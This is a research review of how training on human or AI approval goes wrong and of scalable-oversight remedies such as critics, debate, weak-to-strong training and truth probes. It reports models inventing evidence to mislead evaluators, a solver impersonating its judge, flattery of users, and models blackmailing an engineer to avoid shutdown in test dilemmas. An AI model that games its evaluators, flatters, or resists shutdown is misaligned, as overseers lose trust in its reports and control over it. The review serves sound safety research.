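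Optimising an imperfect score does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting by it cannot do harm. Errors that vary between answers can lower the quality of the selected answer by at most twice the size of the largest error, so the loss is small if the errors are small for every option. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who describe conditions under which quality rises steadily, peaks and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and later recovers. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation tends to find.

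Where these experiments used a reward model as the standard, its judgements were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because real evaluators sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want. New judgements can correct a reward model that predicts evaluators' choices wrongly, but the evaluators may repeat their own mistakes.

### Training that made answers harder to judge

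In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested RLHF with human evaluators on tasks with known right answers. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a benchmark problem.

The evaluators on the reading task were 35 people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, all native English speakers. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged nearly 4,000 words, so few evaluators could have read a whole passage in that time. Ten students experienced in Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

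Wen and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters, using two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements, made without a time limit, of answers and arguments on the same kind of task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. This was roughly how the students judged programs, since in a pilot study they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. The reward's correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between students (0.63) and higher than the correlation between their verdicts and whether the programs were actually correct (0.49).

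Each evaluator saw a question only once, and the researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Correctness barely changed after training, but approval rose in all three cases:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
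| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first reading experiment, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random, partly because the researchers counted "not sure" as disapproval. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in that experiment, 76% in the other reading experiment and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people could not explain the results. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after training, 558 seconds on average against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators had not become careless.

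The models had learned to make wrong answers look right. On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent. In one case it made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Answer A in the care-home example won approval in the same way.

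The trained model's programs were more tangled and had fewer separate parts, which made their logic hard to follow. So the students relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. One such program passed only 27% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58%. The earlier program was easier to reject because its structure was clear and it often failed the first test a student tried.

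As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on a correct reward, which required the right answer in the reading task and a pass on every test in the programming task. People then evaluated the outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators approved far fewer wrong outputs than they had after training on the flawed rewards. Many were unsure on the reading task, because the model had not been trained to give convincing explanations. These results suggest that the misleading outputs came mostly from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

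The programming result needs careful interpretation, because rewarding models for passing two easy tests encourages them to write programs that pass easy tests and fail hard ones. But the students' own verdicts had nearly the same weakness, and the reading results came from reward models that had learned from people. The time limits also matter, because evaluators with an hour for each passage would presumably have caught more invented evidence. Wen and colleagues used small models that would be considered weak today, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

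The experiment nevertheless separates approval from correctness more clearly than the InstructGPT results did. Training on approval made InstructGPT invent less when evaluators could check its answers against a supplied text. In this experiment the evaluators also had the text but too little time to use it, and after the models were trained on approval, evaluators mistook wrong answers for correct ones more often. This could happen without any intent on the models' part, because training rewarded convincing wrong answers and so made them more common.

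Later work found a similar gap without training a model's parameters. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi used a score to judge changes to a prompt. One change imitated the wording of the expected reasons. It raised the agreement between those and the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

### Flattery

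A model can also win approval by praising the person who judges it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their ideas far too readily. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

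Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable measurements. Those measurements had the same weakness as the new reward, since people who enjoy flattery will also approve of it in a trial.

Flattery remains common in newer models. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured how often models praise users more than they deserve. A child who solves a simple sum may deserve warm praise, but the same words to an engineer would be excessive. The researchers therefore estimated how much praise each contribution warranted, given its quality and the user's expected ability, and counted only the excess:

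$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\ \text{praise given} - \text{praise warranted}).$$

They found excessive praise in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. These overall rates depend on the mix of tasks, because the rates varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 0.3% of responses about chemistry and 1.3% about economics, but in 41.9% about moral reasoning, compared with 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. When a user posing as a therapist gave a shallow reason for a moral view, Claude called the answer nuanced and said that most people would not reach it naturally.

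The pattern fits the difference between questions whose answers can be checked and questions that call for judgement. A model that praises a wrong answer in chemistry contradicts a fact, and training on problems with known answers would discourage that. There is no comparably clear fact to show that a model is wrong to call a weak moral argument thoughtful. But Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test what caused the praise, so training on human approval is only a plausible explanation.

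People also disagree about how much praise is too much. Two experienced schoolteachers, given only a definition of praise, judged the same responses. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.58, where 1 is perfect, and each teacher's agreement with the researchers averaged 0.45. Different judges would therefore produce different rates, though the change would hardly be enough to remove a gap as wide as the one between chemistry and morals.

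### Persuasion by capable systems

Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their formulas might stop working once models could manipulate whoever was scoring them. They thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this, but models have since become far more capable.

Developers cannot assume that experienced, well-motivated evaluators will resist a bad argument. Small models misled Wen's evaluators, who had relevant experience and earned more for correct verdicts. If persuasive answers get higher marks whether or not they are true, training will favour persuasion, and a more capable model may find better ways to persuade.

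Not every model learns to mislead its evaluators, and persuasion can also help people reach the truth, as when a model explains clearly why a popular belief is wrong. The risk of being misled is greatest when evaluators can judge only the argument. A programmer can test code thoroughly, however convincing the explanation that comes with it, but a psychiatrist rating a piece of advice has no such test.

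## Whether training can go beyond what people can check

AI systems increasingly produce work that is too long or too specialised for people to check unaided. Some researchers think training can succeed even on such work. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, set out much of their case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), arguing that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it and that AI systems can make evaluation easier still. Others hope that a model trained on cases people can check will behave just as well on cases they can't.

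Leike thought people would need only one system that does alignment research better than they do, rather than having to oversee every future system this way. They could then evaluate its research instead of doing their own. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he wrote that the problem "increasingly looks solvable", although some early models with a lot of reinforcement learning had lied or gamed their tests.

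### When judging is easier than producing

Judging something is often easier than doing it. You can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play, and compare two phones without being able to build one. Leike's most relevant example is academic research. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in all. Even so, two committees that judged the same papers agreed on 77% of their decisions.

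Leike calls this agreement incredibly high, but committees reject most papers, so they would often agree by chance. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.39. The InstructGPT contractors, choosing between two answers, agreed 73% of the time, a kappa of 0.46. Reviewers clearly learn something in 12 hours, though less than the raw figure suggests.

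Leike also lists exceptions, where doing a task is easier than checking it. It is easy to sign your name but hard to tell whether a signature is genuine. Buyers cannot measure what is in a food supplement, so the market is full of poor ones. In a more extreme case from computer science, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. In practice a customer could refuse any program whose behaviour was unclear and ask for a simpler one. That works if good solutions can be made easy to check, and if nobody is trying to make a bad one look simple.

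Someone hiding a flaw has an advantage over a reviewer, because they need only one hiding place while the reviewer has to look everywhere. Leike's example is a backdoor that an attacker can plant in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the training code. Leike also doubts that reviewing untrusted code is always easier than writing it when the code is too risky for reviewers to run.

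However, a flaw that is hard to find may be easy to confirm. A reviewer who would never have spotted a security flaw in 10,000 lines of code can test the claim that one line lets strangers read private files. AI systems could therefore search for flaws, and people could check what the systems report.

### Critiques written by AI

An AI critic reads a request and an answer and lists the answer's faults, which the evaluator considers before giving a verdict. Training a critic is difficult because people have to judge which critiques are good, and a critique may claim a fault too obscure for them to assess. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI avoided this problem by planting the faults. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code,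 already knowing what a good critique should mention. OpenAI used these rankings to train the critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF.

CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported bugs that weren't there. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

Newer critics can find faults in whole scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. In the care-home example, a critic with the same weakness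 might catch the false figure in answer A but not notice that the answer contains no question about the mother's wishes.

Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could have improved its score by objecting to everything. *PRISM* (2026) counted both the flaws found and the false alarms. Its most thorough AI reviewer found 64% of a pooled list of critical flaws, compared with 31% for individual human reviewers. About 3.6% of the flaws that AI reviewer raised were invalid, compared with 16.2% for another AI reviewer. Both figures for invalid flaws are minimum estimates, because the checking procedure tended to accept flaws as valid.

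A good AI critic does not necessarily make the person using it more accurate. The most informative experiment on this is in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. People recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times, and its most common verdict was used. The AI was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

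On 280 sentences, however, at most 62% of the AI's usable attempts agreed with one another. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, and people were right on 71.3%. Using human verdicts for these sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's output to help with the doubtful sentences. When the AI's verdict was right, accuracy was 71.3% for unaided people and 86% for those who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw all this did worse than unaided people, and the gain and loss roughly cancelled out. Showing only search results and quoted passages worked better. It raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. With this kind of help and a majority vote among raters, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

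In a later round, the evidence no longer helped the same pool of raters, who had improved with practice to 82.7% accuracy without help. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Developers would therefore have to keep testing whether their critics still help. The earlier gains also concern factual accuracy, for which Jain and colleagues could get reliable answers from careful raters.

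If critiques are hard to judge, another AI could criticise them. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that people were 66.3% accurate on mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, 82.5% accurate when they judged critiques of answers, and 90.6% accurate when they judged critiques of critiques. Much of this rise came from the extra effort involved, because each stage builds on the work of earlier ones. When the researchers used majority votes to make the total effort comparable, the figures were 81.8%, 86.6% and 90.6%, which reduced the improvement from about 24 points to about 9.

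### Debate before a judge

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a less capable judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. If so, each debater would have a reason to expose the other's errors, and honesty would be the winning strategy.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, is the most thorough test of debate as a training method. One model plays both the solver, which answers a mathematics problem and shows its working, and the critic, which argues against the solution in a limited number of words. A weaker model, which stays fixed during training, judges the final answer by voting eight times on whether it is correct. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver earns a reward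 of 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

In a comparison run, the same model was trained with the judge but no critic. The judge's scores kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before and the solver's accuracy held up.

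The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 0.45.$$

The two-point gain is small. Staying near the peak is more valuable, because developers who lack the true answers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so would not know when to stop training.

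The main failure was that the critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually lead to this unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented the lengthening, but they also leave the critic little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the judge's weakness.

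In another test, they trained the critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly. A system that can detect an error may therefore still fail to convince a weaker judge of it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic problems, and compared debate with having one model defend its own answer. In three of the five pairings, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, with right and wrong answers weighted equally. In the other two it made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings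 are too few to establish this as a rule. Further rounds of argument had no measurable effect, so at least in this setting, most of the benefit came from a single critique.

Debate also helps some people correct their judgements. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, such as supersonic airliners. About half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. When participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one side, there was no real change (51.3% to 48.8%).

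This group started below the 50% that guessing would give. Because it had only about 90 people, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing either. The experiment is good evidence that debate can undo false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leads people to the truth. Weighting the votes of several judges by their confidence raised accuracy further, to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

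A lone adviser can do more harm as it becomes more capable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier study in which advisers argued for the wrong answer as often as the right one. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and so became less accurate. Debate at least gives the judge an opposing case, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether debate or similar methods work for research tasks without crisp criteria of success. The three psychiatrists, for instance, might still have applied different standards after hearing excellent arguments on both sides.

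### Strong students with weak teachers

Evaluators might not have to judge every hard case correctly if a capable model can work out what they were trying to reward. Researchers study this by using a small AI model in place of the evaluator. They train the small model on correct answers, have it label new questions, and train a larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. If the larger model becomes more accurate than the small one, they call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

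They measure success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak teacher}}.$$

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student recovers is $(70-60)/(80-60)$, or 50%.

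In this example, the student must disagree with its teacher on at least 10 of every 100 questions. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would score 60% and recover nothing. The method therefore works only if the student fails to learn part of what is in its training data. This can happen if the correct rule is easier to learn than the teacher's mistakes, and stopping training early can help.

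Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published the first large set of results in December 2023. GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when training also encouraged it to keep its own confident answers. But on predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to RLHF, students recovered only about 10%. Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its teacher, helped with chess puzzles but not with predicting preferences. That counts against the hope that each generation of AI could simply supervise the next.

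Later methods try to identify which labels to trust. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the larger model learns to predict which questions it can already answer. It then trains on its own answers to those and on adjusted weak labels for the rest. The paper reports that this improved generalisation when a 1.8-billion-parameter model supplied the weak labels for a 14-billion-parameter model.

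Systematic mistakes remain the main obstacle. Suppose that 30 of the teacher's 40 mistakes in every 100 questions come from approving any answer with a precise figure, and that the other 10 are scattered at random. A capable student could learn to avoid the scattered mistakes and reach 70%. But "approve precise figures" is an easy rule to learn, so making the student more capable might not raise its accuracy any further. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites theoretical work concluding that students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows them to correct these. It also warns that confidently wrong labels can make training fail altogether when new cases differ from the ones the teacher learned from. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that in its statistical model, training on biased weak labels does not lead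 to the true answer even with unlimited data. It proposes a procedure that does better in theory but is impractical.

People may be worse teachers than small models in this respect. GPT-4 had no special familiarity with the mistakes of a GPT-2-sized model, but a model trained on much of what people have written has seen many examples of human mistakes and may reproduce them easily.

### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

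Developers who know of a systematic mistake could describe it to the model instead of hoping the model will ignore it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) proposes pairing each training example with a description of the evaluator who judged it, for instance as easily swayed or politically partisan. After training, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator, even though no such evaluator judged the training examples. If this works, the model learns how an evaluator's weaknesses affect which answers earn rewards, and can work out what an evaluator without them would reward.

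In one test, a model with 7 billion parameters saw a one-digit addition and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. If the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing, where $s$ is the evaluator's suggestibility. Training used values of $s$ from 0.5 to 1.5, and each prompt described the evaluator by stating the value. After training, when the prompt gave a suggestibility of zero, the model wrongly endorsed the user's answer in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Shuffling the descriptions, so that they no longer matched the rewards, removed the benefit.

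These are averages over nine training runs, which differed only in their random starting conditions. In six runs the model learned to use the description well, but in the other three it kept agreeing with users much as it had before training. Developers who ran the method once would have to test whether it had worked.

The rewards also made this test fairly easy. Whenever $s$ was below 1, pointing out the user's mistake earned more reward than agreeing. If the values of $s$ were evenly spread, half of the evaluators in training rewarded honesty more, and the model could tell which half from the description. A model without descriptions earned 1 on average for agreeing with a wrong answer, the same as for honesty, so the rewards did not clearly favour either. The test therefore shows that a model can learn to tell good evaluators from bad ones and do more of what the good ones rewarded, but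 not that it can overcome a mistake every evaluator makes.

In the other test, Harris and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on political articles written from four slanted viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative, and included a description naming each article's viewpoint. When they then asked for unbiased writing, 64.8% of the results were even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without descriptions. Before any slanted training, the model scored 82.0%. Training without descriptions therefore lowered the score by 32 points, and adding descriptions made the drop 15 points smaller.

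That training included no unbiased evaluator, so the model had to go further beyond its examples. But the evaluators it learned from were slanted in opposite directions, and balanced writing lies somewhere between them. If they had all shared the same slant, balanced writing would have fallen outside the range of the examples. The AI model that gave the marks was also closely related to the one that wrote the training articles, so it may have favoured familiar writing.

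The method could fail in several ways with more capable systems. Developers can describe only the weaknesses they know about. A model that has learned to satisfy whatever evaluator the prompt describes might, when told that the evaluator is ideal, produce what people imagine an ideal evaluator would like. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule this out, because such a model could match every label in training. A capable model might also detect that its real evaluator is in a hurry and respond to that instead of the description. The training also teaches the model how to satisfy poor evaluators as well as good ones. In the arithmetic test, the flattery returned when the prompt described a more suggestible evaluator.

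### Training that carried over to other situations

Anthropic has tested how far good behaviour in its own models carries over from one kind of situation to another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, chose blackmail in up to 96% of trials.

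The obvious remedy was to train models on similar dilemmas with good responses. This improved their scores on the test but not on separate audits of their behaviour. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the work, training on responses in which the model simply behaved well reduced the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%. Adding ethical reasoning to the same responses reduced it to 3%.

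Training on advice carried over much better. In this training, the user rather than the AI faces a dilemma, where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model learns to give thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution. After this training, older Claude models almost stopped misbehaving when they faced fictional dilemmas of their own. Clauday reports that 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of advice improved behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of material resembling the test. Documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

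This is good evidence that training can change behaviour in situations unlike those it covered. But the new situations were no harder to judge, since anyone who reads the transcript can see that blackmail is wrong. The results are therefore weaker evidence about whether good behaviour would carry over to work whose faults people cannot recognise.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation of why some training carries over. The researchers first trained models on artificial documents about the principles the models were supposed to follow, then on the usual examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which principles their documents had described. Developers can therefore influence what a model learns from examples without having to judge more of its answers.

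Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original test, according to an Anthropic article quoted in the forum post *teaching claude why*. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described leading models from across the industry sabotaging code and assisting fraud in new test scenarios. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that training meant to shape Claude's character often changes its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

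## What has been read from inside models

Developers who want to know what a model leaves out of its answers can look at its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. If Christiano and colleagues are right that a model represents facts its evaluators cannot see, those facts should affect the activations. Since 2022 researchers have tried to extract such facts from activations, first as yes-or-no answers and more recently as sentences.

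### A probe that needs no labels

The usual tool is a probe, a small model that uses another model's activations to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. Training a probe normally takes labelled examples, which people cannot provide for things they cannot check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses no labels.

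CCS relies on the fact that a clear yes-or-no question cannot have both answers. The researchers write out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activations for each text. From these they subtract the average activations of all texts with the same ending, so that the probe cannot succeed just by detecting the word "Yes". The probe then gives a probability that each text is true, $p^+$ for the one ending in "Yes" and $p^-$ for the one ending in "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

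$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+,p^-\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises it unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. For the question about cats, the loss works out like this:

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
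| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers average $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ to get an answer. With 0.9 and 0.2, that gives an 85% chance that cats are mammals. The last row also has no loss, although its answer is wrong. CCS therefore sorts questions into two groups without showing which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. A few questions with known answers would be enough to identify the "yes" group.

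The researchers tested CCS on ten sets of questions, ranging from judging whether a film review was positive to common-sense reasoning. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed. CCS probes trained on one kind of question often worked on others. Those trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets.

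Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models give wrong answers by putting several incorrectly answered questions before each new one. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS, which uses the same model's activations, rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's activations therefore seem to have contained correct answers that the model did not output. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was unusual, not because the answers in it were wrong.

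### Other features that fit equally well

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss does not single out truth. A probe can get the same zero loss as a perfect truth detector by detecting any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters. It gives $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ to every question with the property, and the reverse to every question without it. The loss is zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero.

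The proof does not show that CCS will find such a probe. A linear probe, the simple kind that Burns and colleagues used, can only pick up what is easy to find in the activations, and that might happen to be truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each film-review prompt. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and in many training runs it sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

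Opinions are common in real data, unlike the added word "Banana". In another experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert everyone agrees with, and gave a random opinion from her about each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review. In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice sorting other texts by topic and always mislabelling the ones about companies because she disliked capitalism. It didn't include her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS runs still gave the answer Alice would have given about companies, while doing well on other topics.

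Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have the same problem. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent, so further tests of consistency would not distinguish them from the model's own beliefs. A probe could therefore become a human simulator even though it reads activations and is trained without human labels.

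The experiments are weaker evidence that models store a separate set of beliefs for Alice. The probe that seemed to follow her stated opinion might only have detected whether the word "positive" appeared twice, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to fix the method by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. That should help with a distraction like "Banana", but it gives no reason to expect that what remains is the model's own view.

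Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all of Farquhar's experiments, but they can fail when statements are negated. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes were right about 82.6% of statements from a new subject, scientific facts. When some of these facts were negated, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 52.6%, or 60.1% with activations from an earlier layer. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the training data but not in the negated facts.

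Later probes carry over better to new kinds of text. The ones in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) were trained on plain sentences and still worked on chat conversations. Given a random pair of one true and one false statement, they ranked the true one higher 92% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B and 99% of the time for Qwen 3 8B. But the paper warns that they may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. The difference matters for plausible falsehoods, such as false beliefs that were common in an earlier era.

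### Models with something to hide

Experimenters need to know the right answers to test whether a method recovers knowledge that evaluators lack, so they use questions they can answer themselves and withhold the answers from the method.

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes on prompts without Bob, where the models answered correctly. Suppose a model adds correctly for everyone else but gives Bob totals that are one too high. A probe that detects what the model is about to answer will be wrong about Bob's sums, while one that detects the true total will be right. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeats the experiment on a different kind of network, reports that linear probes can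 recover the correct answer in Bob's prompts even though their training data included none of those prompts.

This result is encouraging, but the design may make the task easier than it would be in practice. These models could already answer the questions, and a little extra training taught them to give wrong answers when a cue appears. The simplest way to do that may be to work out the right answer and change it near the end, so a probe can still find it in the middle layers. A model trained for a long time to satisfy mistaken evaluators might instead produce the answer they want without working out the true one.

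*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) is closer to the story of the diamond and the camera. In its datasets, several measurements are supposed to show whether something good has happened. They can all be positive either because it did happen or because something interfered with the measurements, and a detector has to tell which. Simple techniques beat the baselines but left considerable room for improvement. According to the paper, nobody has yet built datasets that capture the difficulties of real tampering.

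*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses a more natural test, with models that withhold facts because of censorship rather than because an experimenter trained them to. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly anyway, so they must have some of the knowledge.

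The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and chose the 100 that a Qwen3 model answered least accurately. They used ten of these to tune the methods and 90 to test them. To build an answer key, they asked GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, each question 20 times. They kept a fact only if it came up at least three times and another model confirmed it, which left more than 1,500 facts. Each method then had ten attempts at each question. A fact counted as recovered if the attempts stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

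The largest gain came from training a smaller Qwen3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on general examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. This raised the share of facts recovered from 26% to 73%. The training data included none of these facts, so the model must already have stored them.

Two other methods worked well without changing the model. One added 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions to the conversation. The other dropped the chat format and gave the model an unfinished document to continue. The document described an exchange with a censored AI, quoted its evasive reply, and stopped where an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer. Both methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B.

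None of these methods removed all the falsehoods, and they may not have made the models any more honest. Replacing the truthful answers with random chat produced much of the same benefit, as did extra training on an ordinary set of instructions. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that some of the best techniques simply disrupt the habit of censorship. Disrupting it is enough to recover facts from a model whose censorship is shallow, but might work less well on a model that concealed things for its own reasons.

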